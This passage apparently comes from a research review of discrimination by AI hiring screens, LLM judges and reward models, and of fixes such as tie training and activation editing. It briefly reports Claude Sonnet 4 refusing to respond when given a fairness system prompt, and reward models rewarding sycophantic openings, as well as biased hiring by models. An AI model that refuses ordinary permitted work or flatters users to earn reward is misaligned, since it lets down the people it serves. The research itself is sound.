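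This fits the order of the effects only roughly, since race appears more often than gender in the examples about equality but produces the smaller advantage. With three groups, many other differences between them could explain the order. It is also odd that examples supporting equal standing would teach a model to prefer women over equally qualified men. The model may have learned a broader lesson from them than their writers intended. Because the data are public, researchers could retrain the model with more examples about disability and see whether the penalty changes.

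The researchers also measured how far changing one label moved the network's activations toward choosing the relabeled candidate. They started with two candidates described as White men without disabilities and changed one label on the first. They compared the results at every layer of the post-trained Olmo 3 32B with those of its pre-trained version. The early layers showed almost no difference. At the last layer, post-training had moved the choice toward Black candidates by 0.440 and women by 0.267, and away from disabled candidates by 0.083.

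These measurements show roughly where in the network the labels begin to affect the model's choice. They don't meet the mediation criterion, because they track the model's leaning toward an answer rather than an estimate of how good the candidate is. A taste and a belief would both shift the activations toward the same choice.

### Audits that disagree about the direction

Other audits have found gaps in both directions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of entry-level applications that differed only in the name, and asked whether to call each applicant. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, recommended calling applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap found in a large field experiment with American companies. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black-sounding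 names, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap.

The gender gap changed in a similar way. GPT-3.5 favored men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favored women, by as much as 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

Any true differences between applicants can't have changed sign between the release of one model and the next, so GPT-3.5's preference and the later preference for Black-sounding names can't both have been accurate inferences. At least some of these models must have had false beliefs or something like a taste.

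Gao and colleagues suggest that the older model reproduced a bias in its pre-training text and that later post-training overcorrected it. Wang, Shen and Thaler's findings fit the overcorrection but fit the pre-training explanation less well, because their pre-trained models already slightly favored Black candidates. The two studies used different markers (names and stated race), and GPT-3.5 had also gone through post-training.

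Several differences in method help explain why other audits disagree:

- *The kind of model.* Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* covers models that retrieve résumés for a job instead of answering a question about them. White-associated names came out ahead in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. These figures count how often each side led, not by how much.
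- *The combination of traits.* An and colleagues' experiment with about 361,000 invented résumés, described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, found that leading models favored women but put Black men at a disadvantage. An audit that averages over men and women could miss this.
- *What else a name conveys.* Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, checked how models read the names in their audit, and found that names signaling race also signaled social class. A gap between names can therefore be a response to class, or to the whole bundle.
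- *Noise.* The same researchers first compared the spread among six groups with the difference between two runs on one input, and thought they had found a substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are on average 2.25 times as far apart as two random numbers, so most of the disparity was an illusion. After correcting this, they found only small effects in hiring, with White men's names scoring lowest.

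Some recent audits find little or no bias. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), for example, reports this result for four models given names that signal race, ethnicity or Indian caste. Results on gender are more consistent. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites Rozado's audit of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly all the models preferred women.

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as more qualified than men with the same résumé and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar paid to men. Neither a simple taste for hiring women nor a single belief about their ability would produce both results. The models may have answered the pay question by predicting what employers usually offer, including the effects of those employers' discrimination.

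### Names and dialect point in opposite directions

A model's taste for or against Black people should affect its judgments whichever marker reveals an applicant's race. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) compared two markers in the same 19 models. In one experiment, models answered yes-or-no questions about short biographies that differed only in a first name. In the other, they judged messages and introductions written in either standard American English or African American Language, with the same content in both.

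| Question | Change in "yes" answers with a Black name | Change with the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person hireable? | +3.1 points | −30.5 points |
| Is this person self-disciplined? | −6.0 points | −14.8 points |

All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable on average, and all 19 rated writers of the dialect as less hireable. A taste for or against the group itself can't explain both results. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias about names, which is easiest to check because anyone can compare "Lakisha" with "Emily", and left the less visible bias about dialect alone.

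The dialect results look more like an inference. Ratings of intelligence, education and self-discipline fell along with hireability, as they would if the dialect lowered the models' estimate of the person's ability. With names, the self-discipline rating fell but hireability rose, as if training had added a bonus on top of an unfavorable belief. These patterns are only suggestive, because the models answered each question separately and may not have used one answer to reach another. The dialect experiment also had only 15 pairs of introductions.

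If the penalty on dialect is an inference, much of it is probably inaccurate. An introduction in dialect may help predict whether a person will follow the conventions of office writing, but it is weak evidence of intelligence, since African American Language has its own rules and speaking it isn't a failure to learn the standard ones. But the 15 introductions come with no records of job performance, so nobody can measure the size of the error.

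### Gender in the wording of a résumé

Wording can also reveal an applicant's gender after the name is removed. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) summarizes a November 2026 *PNAS* paper. In that study, six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random. With direct references to gender removed, a classifier could still identify the applicant's gender 81% of the time. Hiding names from a hiring screen may therefore not hide gender, at least when a language model wrote the résumé.

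The average gap in screening scores between men and women was close to zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. A belief that people are suited to the jobs their own sex usually does would produce that pattern, as would a taste for hiring people who look typical of the job, but a general taste for either sex would not. Bot Mutiny also notes that results depended on the model and on whether the applicant's gender came from a name or an explicit statement. These differences may explain why Wang, Shen and Thaler found an advantage for women in nearly every occupation.

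### Perceived competence without a hiring gap

Fuentes and Mueller found a general "expertise" direction, but it poorly predicted which applicants Llama 3 8B accepted. They built a second direction specific to hiring by taking the difference between activations for résumés that suited a role and activations for résumés from unrelated fields.

This direction separated accepted from rejected applicants much better. Pushing Llama's activations against it cut the hiring rate from 95% to 3%, so it is a more plausible candidate for the estimate that drives the decision. But in the smaller Gemma model, a similar push lowered the rate only from 49% to 39%.

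These models showed no significant gap between groups in a hiring test that used only 111 résumés for one IT job. A gap as large as the one Wang, Shen and Thaler found for women would change the decision on only three or four of those résumés, and a test this small could easily miss it. The result is therefore weak evidence that the internal differences between groups have no effect on hiring.

### Four million real applications

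All of these experiments use invented applicants or edited résumés. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of a screening system that employers used. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, it trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

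Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators generally look more closely when the ratio falls below 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was significantly below 0.8 in 10.6% of positions, and those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 14.7%.

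These disparities could have any of the causes that economists describe. The games contain no names, so race can affect the score only through how people play. The traits that the games measure may predict job performance and differ between groups of applicants. They may instead be spurious features, which distinguish current employees from other people but don't affect how well anyone works. Or the current employees may reflect the tastes of the managers who hired them, in which case a model trained to find similar people will accurately reproduce those tastes.

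Competition may not correct a mistake that many employers share. Forty-two of the pymetrics models screened applicants for more than one company. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, so they could compare selection rates but couldn't run an outcome test. If employers supplied performance records for the people they hired, researchers could compare Black and White employees who had received the same score. They would still learn little about applicants whom the models rejected and who were never hired.

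## Group beliefs that models form from their own decisions

An employer learns how well people work only by hiring them. The same is true of a hiring model that learns from the results of its own choices, so it can form a false belief about a group and never get the evidence against it. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) tested this with invented groups. A model is unlikely to have picked up a dislike of these groups in training, so this is the cleanest case so far of inaccurate statistical discrimination by a model.

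### Forty hires in Toma City

The game comes from an experiment on people by Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025), *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*. The player recommends workers for jobs in a made-up town, Toma City, whose residents come from four villages called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, a job opens and one person from each village applies. The player knows only which village each applicant comes from. After picking one, the player learns whether that person was a good fit and, if so, earns a point.

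The 20 jobs fall into four types, which differ in the warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors and teachers rank high on both, lawyers and bankers only on competence, childcare aides and receptionists only on warmth, and janitors and cashiers on neither. Every applicant has a 90% chance of succeeding at every job.

The *stratification index* measures how strongly a player sorts the groups into different types of job. If pⱼ is the share of a group's hires that went to job type j, the group's entropy is

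H = −Σ pⱼ · log₂ pⱼ

A group's entropy is 2 if its hires are spread evenly over the four types of job and 0 if they are all in one. The index is 2 minus the average entropy of the groups. Suppose a player hires ten people from each group, seven for one type of job, two for another and one for a third. Each group's entropy is about 1.16, so the index is 0.84.

| How each group's ten hires divide among job types | Index | Comparison with the experiments |
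|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 2, 1 | 0.24 | Random assignment scores 0.25 |
| 7, 2, 1, 0 | 0.84 | People average 0.84 |
| 8, 2, 0, 0 | 1.28 | Frontier models average a little more, 1.39 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 | Complete sorting |

Random assignment scores above zero because ten people rarely divide evenly among four types. The index also measures sorting, not exclusion. A player who gave all 40 jobs to Tufas would score close to zero, since Tufas would then do every type of work.

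The frontier models in the study, all from 2024 and 2025, were GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-R1. Within model families, newer and larger versions tended to sort more, even though newer models do better on standard bias tests, in which they answer one question at a time. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw sharper conclusions from earlier results.

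The game may encourage sorting, because its wording includes the phrase "jobs may require different kinds of skills" and the applicants differ only in their village. But the human players sorted much less under the same conditions.

### Whether the pattern was there at the start

If the models' beliefs came from training, each village should end up in much the same jobs in every run of the game. Wu and colleagues therefore measured how much a group's jobs varied between runs. For comparison, they replaced the villages with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and the original jobs with jobs stereotypically linked to each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again sorted strongly, with indexes from 1.21 to 1.52. But the variation between runs was only 0.14 to 0.30, substantially lower than in the original game, which suggests that the models mostly reproduced associations from training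 in this version. With invented villages, the roles depended much more on what happened during play.

Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception. When it answered without reasoning first, its variation between runs was only 0.30 even with the invented villages.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models associated villages with jobs before any learning could occur. They gave five of the models one vacancy at a time, with no history, and pooled 400 such decisions for each model and prompt style. The index ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. They concluded that the models started with no such associations, since all the scores were below 0.25, the value for random assignment.

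That baseline is too lenient because it applies to 40 decisions. Random choices even out as decisions accumulate, and 400 of them would give an index of only about 0.02. By this standard, Claude (0.23) and Qwen (0.19) had some initial leaning when they answered directly. Since Claude's roles also varied little between runs, the game may have amplified a leaning it already had. The other models' starting scores were lower, and every starting score was far below the models' average of 1.39 after 40 rounds.

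An audit that compared counterfactual pairs in fresh conversations would miss most of this discrimination, because the model develops it only after making some decisions and seeing the results.

### Why the false belief survives

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) explain the mechanism in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*. Imagine a player who begins by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s successes and f failures with a group, the player's best estimate of its success rate is

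estimate = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The estimate for each of the four groups starts at 50%. If the first hire is a Tufa who succeeds, the estimate for Tufas rises to 67%, and after a second success to 75%. The other groups stay at 50%, so the player has a reason to keep hiring Tufas. If a Reku gets a chance and fails, which happens one time in ten, the estimate for Rekus drops to 33%. The player may then never hire another Reku, so an underestimate can last indefinitely. Overestimates tend to get corrected, because the player keeps hiring from that group and sees the failures.

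In simulations, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths used Thompson sampling, a standard strategy that draws a plausible success rate for each group at random and picks the group with the highest draw. Although this strategy explores more when the success rates are uncertain, the simulated players still tended to settle on one group and underrate the rest, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

People did the same in a simpler game with one kind of task, where every group again had a 90% success rate. Those who chose their own partners gave average estimates of 86%, 67%, 57% and 42%, from the group they picked most to the one they picked least. Those who met partners at random gave estimates of 93%, 88%, 83% and 76%.

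A follow-up with 2,005 people tested whether choosing a group makes people attached to it, which would be closer to a taste. Some participants only watched a replay of another person's choices and results. The gap between their estimates for the groups was slightly larger than among people who had chosen for themselves. So the one-sided evidence was enough to produce the false beliefs, without commitment to one's own decisions.

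To hire by job type, a model must also generalize between similar jobs, for example by treating a Tufa's success as a banker as a reason to hire Tufas as lawyers. Each of the 20 jobs comes up only about twice in 40 rounds, so a model that merely repeated successful pairings could not sort groups into types of job as strongly as these models did. Tech Brew, a technology news outlet, describes a model whose hire failed as a doctor purely by chance. The model then avoided hiring that group as doctors and gave its members jobs as janitors.

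Unlike the self-fulfilling beliefs in Arrow's model, this belief stays false, because the workers' abilities never change. It survives because nobody tests it. Competition wouldn't correct it either. A player who hires only Tufas as bankers succeeds 90% of the time, exactly as often as one who knows the truth, so the mistake harms only the workers and doesn't give better-informed employers the advantage that Aigner and Cain expected.

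Models also explore too little in tasks unrelated to social groups. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) used a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Most of the models did worse than people, with o1 as the exception. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that models often do significantly worse than simple search rules and improve only slightly with more attempts.

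### What changes the models' choices

Wu and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the sorting, and their results also help identify its cause.

Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's output more random, did not make models hire evenly across groups. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a little randomness seldom changes a choice that a model strongly favors, whether from taste or belief. Asking models to reason before answering was also not enough on its own, but it helped when combined with some of the other changes.

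When every group's success rate was lowered from 90% to 10%, most first hires failed, so the models had no successful group to stay with and tried more groups. The index fell, for example to 1.23 for Llama 4 Maverick when it answered directly and to 0.31 when it reasoned first. This drop is clearer evidence of inference, because a fixed liking for one group in a given type of job would not depend on how often workers succeed. But the index fell below the random baseline only for GPT-4o without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning.

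The improvement was also smaller under more realistic conditions. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what share of the population could succeed at each job, and used its answers, which ranged from 6% to 87%, as the success rates. With these rates, GPT-4o's index was 0.82 without reasoning and 0.60 with it.

Next, they gave the models more information about each person. The task in this version was to place refugees from four groups in Canadian cities. The table shows how much the index fell on average when the descriptions included these details.

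| Details added | Average fall in the index |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.59 |
| Age and education | 0.70 |
| Hair color | 0.25 |
| Tattoo shape | 0.44 |
| Hair color and tattoo shape | 0.42 |

Age and education together reduced the models' reliance on the group more than hair color and tattoos did, as one would expect if models rely more on traits that could plausibly explain success. Some models still relied on the group, and the index for Gemini and Claude stayed around 0.7.

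Wu and colleagues assigned the ages and levels of education at random. If success did not depend on them, a model that switched from judging by group to judging by education may only have replaced one false belief with another. The index would not show this, because it measures only sorting by group. Irrelevant details could also lower the index by giving the model other grounds for choosing.

Appeals to fairness had less effect than paying for diversity. Wu and colleagues told the models to try to be fair, described the town as one that values diversity, or added a system prompt about equality and fairness. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to respond when given that system prompt. These appeals sometimes reduced the sorting, but they contain no evidence about the groups, so a model that believes Rekus make poor doctors may still treat hiring someone else as fair.

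None of these changes involved telling the model that every group succeeds 90% of the time, which would have been the most direct test for a false belief.

### Does a diversity bonus correct the belief?

The most effective change was to pay for variety. Each hire earned a bonus of

1 / (1 + number of people from that group already hired for that type of job)

on top of the point for success. With this bonus, nearly all the models sorted less than random assignment would, and less than people with the same incentive. Gemini was the exception.

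The bonus can change whom a model hires without changing its beliefs. Suppose a model has hired five Tufas for office jobs, all successfully, and no Rekus. It estimates a success rate of 86% for Tufas and 50% for Rekus. With the bonus added, another Tufa is worth 0.86 + 0.17 = 1.03 points, while a Reku is worth 0.50 + 1 = 1.50. The model will hire the Reku even though it still gives him a lower chance of success.

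The bonus would also work on a prejudiced employer. An employer who knew that both groups succeed 90% of the time, but disliked Rekus enough to give up half a point to avoid them, would value the Tufa at 1.07 and the Reku at 1.40 with the bonus. The bonus's success is therefore weak evidence about whether taste or belief caused the sorting.

Still, the bonus gives the model evidence it would otherwise lack. Most of the Rekus it hires will succeed, so its estimate of them should rise. Wu and colleagues did not measure the models' beliefs after the bonus, so we don't know whether that happened.

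People's beliefs did change to some extent. Bai and colleagues assigned 807 participants to the ordinary hiring game or to one of three altered versions. One offered a diversity bonus, another lowered the success rate, and the third made two of the groups unavailable most of the time. All three made hiring more even and reduced the differences that participants saw in the groups' trustworthiness and competence, though the effect on these impressions was weaker. The third version paid nothing for diversity, so having to try other groups was enough to make people's impressions of the groups more similar.

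After the bonus rounds, a researcher could ask the model to estimate each group's success rate. Removing the bonus and watching whom the model hires next would be less conclusive, because a model that correctly believed the groups were equal would lose nothing by hiring from only one of them.

### When the groups really differ

The same mechanism can hide real differences. In another version of the game, each group had a 90% chance of success at one type of job, 85% at another, 80% at a third and 75% at the fourth. Afterwards, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was most likely to succeed at each type of job.

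| Group that the model named | After 40 rounds | After 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 26.3% | 26.2% |
| Second best | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Third best | 21.5% | 24.4% |
| Worst | 23.3% | 18.9% |

Guessing would find the best group 25% of the time. The test is hard because 40 rounds allow only two or three trials of each group at each type of job. A player who tried all the groups equally and named the one with the best record would be right only about a third of the time. After 80 rounds, that player would be right about 39% of the time, but the models did no better than they had after 40. The longer game is therefore stronger evidence that the models explored badly or failed to use what they had seen.

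The diversity bonus hurts performance when real differences between groups are large. In a version where each group was suited to a different type of job, the bonus lowered the models' success rate by discouraging correct matches.

### Groups of agents

Guo and Xu (2026), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, first posted in August 2025, looked for a similar process among agents that work together. The agents had numbers instead of names, and each had an 80% chance of success at every task. They received random tasks, saw one another's results, talked, and then evaluated each other. In some runs, another agent then took over as boss and assigned the tasks. The models came from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1.

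Within a single run, the evaluations strongly linked particular agents to particular jobs, but these links nearly disappeared when averaged over many runs, so they seem to have formed during the interaction. An index of how strongly agents associated each other with a single type of job averaged about 0.7 when tasks were assigned randomly and 0.9 when a boss assigned them. With four types of job, that means the leading type's share rose from about half to 65%. This fits the exploration account, since a boss who assigns tasks by past results also controls what evidence is gathered next.

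The study is weaker evidence of group discrimination than the hiring game, because a belief that agent 3 is good at data science concerns one individual and rests on that individual's own record. The agents also formed such beliefs under random assignment, where no agent was being avoided, so insufficient exploration can't be the whole cause. They may have read too much into a few results. An LLM evaluator reported stereotypes in 98 to 100% of runs for every family, with or without a boss, so its reports don't help much in comparing conditions.

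Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, found that strong collective biases can arise while agents settle on a shared convention, even if the agents show no bias individually. But *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites an audit in which most reported collective effects among language model agents disappeared or reversed under proper controls.

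That paper, from October 2026, covers 15 models and uses a different game, in which eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups allocate points for ten rounds. In the 12 models that favored their own group because of its label alone, the median effect was about 6 points, but it fell to about 2 when agents could keep points for themselves, which is a weak taste by Becker's measure. The game's history had a more consistent effect. When the researchers scripted a history in which the agents' own group had treated everyone equally, favoritism was close to zero, and when the history showed the group favoring outsiders, all 15 models favored outsiders too.

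## Which fix suits which cause

A company that finds a five-point gap between Olson and Robinson can hide the names from its screen, collect more evidence about each applicant, or correct the screen's estimates for the two groups. Whether each fix works depends on the cause of the gap. The table shows the gap each fix would leave, starting from the scores of 65 and 60 in the earlier examples, where each résumé has a signal of 70 and a reliability of 0.5.

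| Fix | Taste (a penalty of 5) | Accurate inference (true means of 60 and 50) | Inaccurate inference (both means are 60, but the screen assumes 50 for Robinson's group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the marker | 0, with more accurate scores | 0, with less accurate scores | 0, with more accurate scores |
| Average nine signals instead of one | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Supply the true group means | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Hiding the marker closes the gap in every column, but it raises prediction error when the inference was accurate. Suppose half the applicants come from each group, and skill has a variance of 100 within each group. A screen that uses the group has an average squared error of 50. The best linear rule without that information treats everyone as one population with a mean of 55. It gives both applicants 63.3, and its average squared error is 55.6.

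Hiding an applicant's group also works only if nothing else in the application reveals it, and the wording of model-written résumés can reveal gender even without a name. Reward models are harder to fix, because a marker such as length is part of the answer and cannot be hidden. Developers have to change the model so that it stops responding to the marker.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues, whose theory explains how preference training puts weight on a marker that doesn't affect quality, also propose a way to reduce that weight. They call it *tie training*, and it has four steps:

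1. Make pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in the marker, such as a formal and a casual version of the same answer.
2. Choose the winner of each pair at random.
3. Mix these ties with the ordinary comparisons.
4. Train on the mixture in the usual way.

Because the winners are random, any preference for the marker raises the model's average loss. If the model scores the formal version one point higher, its loss is 0.31 when the formal version wins and 1.31 when it loses, or 0.81 on average. If it gives both versions the same score, its loss is always 0.69. The winners have to be random because a model trained only on pairs where the casual version wins would learn to favor casual writing.

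For a single marker, and under the straight-line approximation in their theory, the share of the original weight that survives is at most

αV / [αV + (1 − α)T]

where α is the share of ordinary comparisons in the mixture, V is the average squared difference in the marker within ordinary pairs, and T is the same average within ties. If half the data are ties and V equals T, at least half the weight disappears. Some will remain as long as the ordinary comparisons reward it. With several markers, the guarantee covers a weighted total, so the weight on one of them could still grow.

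In the earlier formality example, this mixture would cut the weight on formality from 1/7 to 1/15 and raise the weight on content from 3/7 to 7/15. The average squared errors would change as follows:

| Formality and helpfulness | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Related as in training | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Unrelated | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Related in the opposite direction | 0.76 | 0.59 |

With tie training, the model gives up a little accuracy while formality remains a good clue, but loses much less than it otherwise would if formality stops being one. If the weight on formality came from a taste, tie training would not reduce accuracy.

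In the experiments by Moya and colleagues, adding ties to the training data as a precaution did almost no harm. Their small neural network had chosen the better option only about 25% of the time when they reversed the spurious correlations. Making a quarter of the training data ties raised that to about 70%. In the hotel task, where 70% of the training data were ties, accuracy stayed at 92% on pairs like those in training. It rose from 74% to 83% when the irrelevant details were unrelated to value, and from 64% to 87% when the relation was reversed. Oddly, accuracy ended up higher on the reversed pairs than on the unrelated ones. The model may have developed a slight bias against those details, or the two test sets may differ in difficulty.

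The main obstacle is making the ties. The two responses in a pair need only be about equally good, but somebody must still judge that they are. If a longer answer is more helpful and a developer labels the pair a tie, the model will learn to ignore something useful.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from October, examines which ties are worth using. A tie changes the model only if the model scores its two versions differently. If that difference is m, the strength of the push is proportional to tanh(m/2), which is about 0.10 when m is 0.2 and 0.76 when m is 2. The simplest rule is therefore to choose the ties with the largest score differences, which an audit with counterfactual pairs would also measure. A more demanding rule also estimates how each tie would change the model's overall reliance on the marker.

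On the hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 ties chosen by the simple rule gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, safe answers usually had more emojis than unsafe ones in training and fewer in testing. Accuracy on that task was 68.4% with the simple rule and 59.3% with random ties. The simple rule was as accurate as the more demanding rule on the hotel task and more accurate on the emoji task.

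Both tasks used edits that the researchers knew would not change quality. In natural data, the supposed ties with the largest score differences may include many pairs in which one response really is better, so this rule could also select the pairs most wrongly labeled as ties.

### Requiring the score to ignore the marker

A stricter goal is *counterfactual invariance*, meaning that changing the marker never changes the score, so S(x, a) = S(x, b) for every content x. A screen meets this goal automatically if its input contains no names or proxies for them.

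In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wanted reward models with this property but thought the necessary pairs were too hard to make, because it isn't clear what the 50-word counterpart of a 100-word answer would be. Instead, they sorted the training responses into bins by the marker, such as short, medium and long, and penalized the reward model when the distribution of scores differed between bins. A conditional version compares the bins separately among chosen responses and among rejected ones.

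Requiring equal distributions is different from requiring invariance. If the two groups of applicants really average 60 and 50, the screen without access to names gives them average scores of 57.8 and 52.2. The screen is invariant, but the penalty would still apply unless it gave less weight to real evidence in the résumés. Invariance implies equal distributions only if the marker is unrelated to everything else that matters, an assumption built into the researchers' causal diagram.

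In one test, the preferred answer opened with "Yes, you are right" in 80% of training pairs. Models trained with an ordinary reward model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of test questions. The conditional penalty reduced that share to 20%, and the unconditional penalty reduced it to 63%.

In another test, models were trained to classify reviews as positive or negative on data in which every positive review mentioned a particular topic, such as food. For Yelp reviews, the conditional penalty nearly removed the bias and raised accuracy to between 97% and 99%. For film reviews, it also reduced the bias, but average accuracy fell from about 74% to 59%. A classifier can become less biased by ignoring much of the review, so a smaller bias does not by itself show that a fix worked.

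The researchers also measured how much race, gender and age affected decisions such as who should get priority for a kidney transplant. When the question only implied these traits, the unconditional penalty cut their average effect from 0.224 to 0.107. The conditional penalty cut it to 0.158 but raised the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264.

### Editing the reward model's internals

Developers can also edit a finished reward model without retraining it. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It compares formatted and plain versions of 500 answers, finds the ten features that respond most strongly and consistently to formatting, and sets them to zero whenever the reward model scores a text.

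They tested the edit on RM-Bench, where reward models choose between correct and incorrect answers in several styles. The correct answer has the richer style in Easy pairs and the plainer style in Hard pairs, while both answers have the same style in Normal pairs. A model that relies on style does well on Easy pairs and badly on Hard ones.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, change the training data instead. They estimate how giving each training pair more weight would affect the model's performance on parts of RM-Bench, then reweight the pairs to improve Hard performance at the expense of Easy, and retrain. They try targets that separate only the three difficulty levels, and others that also separate five subjects. A third approach, in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, holds fewer than 2% of a model's neurons at their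 typical values. That paper also tests an older correction, which estimates the effect of length on the score and subtracts it.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten formatting features removed (average of six models) | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 | 59% |
| Reweighted data, three targets | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | 50% |
| Reweighted data, fifteen targets | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | 65% |
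| Neurons held at typical values (GRM, a small model) | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 | 79% |
| Length effect subtracted (FsfairX, a larger model) | −28.8 | −1.6 | +30.3 | 51% |

The changes are in percentage points. The break-even column is calculated from the Easy and Hard results. If the answer with the richer style is better in more than this share of the pairs that differ in style, the correction lowers accuracy.

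Break-even matters because style usually carries some information about quality. Wang and colleagues cite open preference datasets in which people chose the longer response 56 to 63% of the time. If the longer response were better in 60% of real cases, the three-target reweighting would lose nearly three points on pairs that differ in style, and the fifteen-target version would gain a little under one. RM-Bench has as many Hard results as Easy ones, so style doesn't predict quality there, and the benchmark overstates the benefit of suppressing it. The neuron method has the best ratio partly because it changes so little. On FsfairX, it slightly lowered Hard accuracy.

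A cruder edit can easily overcorrect. Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain text from the activations. One model's Hard accuracy rose from 47% to 82%, but its Easy accuracy fell from 89% to 21%, so the edit replaced a preference for formatting with a strong preference against it.

Fein and colleagues try to fix reward models' failures by removing a single direction from the activations, and they separate the failures that this linear edit can fix from those it can't. Even when the edit works, we learn little about the original cause, because the edit removes a useful clue as readily as a taste.

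### Better evidence for a better guess

If the gap comes from an inference, the company can give the screen better evidence. Nine work samples shrink Robinson's gap to one point and reduce the average squared error from 50 to 10. A company that can afford the samples can also hide the names, so that the screen can't use the group, and lose little accuracy. With nine samples, hiding the names raises the error by only 0.2, to 10.2, instead of by 5.6.

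If one group's signals are less reliable, the fix is to collect more evidence about that group's members. In the earlier example, a signal of 70 left an applicant from group B six points behind one from group A. Four independent signals averaging 70 for the group B applicant would close that gap. For reward models that judge answers in African American Language less well, the equivalent would be more training comparisons in that dialect.

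An LLM judge needs evidence about the answer, such as a *reference answer*, a verified solution to compare against. This helps with mistakes that judges repeat when they grade their own answers, and such mistakes explained most of the apparent self-preference in the experiments by Roytburg and colleagues. But a reference answer does little to show which response is better when both are correct or when the request is for a poem.

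In those cases, a developer can use a panel of different judges. In the medical test by Ansari and colleagues, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. If all eight judges have equal votes, that moves an answer's average rank by only 0.15 positions, and leaving out the judge's vote on its own answer removes the effect. The developer doesn't need to diagnose the cause, because a panel dilutes a taste and a false belief equally. But a panel can't dilute anything that the judges share, such as the liking for model-written product descriptions that Laurito and colleagues found in several models. Judges from one model family may also share errors.

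Correcting the base rates is the right fix only when the cause is a false belief, and it can widen a gap as well as narrow one, as Bohren and colleagues found in a hiring experiment. Putting the true averages in a model's prompt will help only if the model's score depends on a belief that the prompt can change. If the score comes from a weight fixed in training, the averages may make no difference. A model that learns from its own hires may also need an incentive, such as a diversity bonus, to select candidates from groups it has neglected.

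### What happened when employers couldn't ask about criminal records

Hiding a group label can have the opposite effect from hiding evidence about the individual. Many American states and cities have "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. The laws aim to help people with records, and many supporters hoped they would reduce unemployment among black men, who are more likely to have a record.

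For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws barred employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. The applicants were young men with distinctively black or white names, some with a felony conviction. Among employers that asked about records, applicants without a conviction were 63% more likely to get a callback than those with one. At companies that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants before the change and 43% more after it.

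The gap grew once employers could no longer see who had a criminal record. A fixed dislike of black applicants should have been just as strong before the change, so the growth points to inference. Employers seem to have used race to guess who had a record. Agan and Starr think these guesses exaggerated the real difference in conviction rates.

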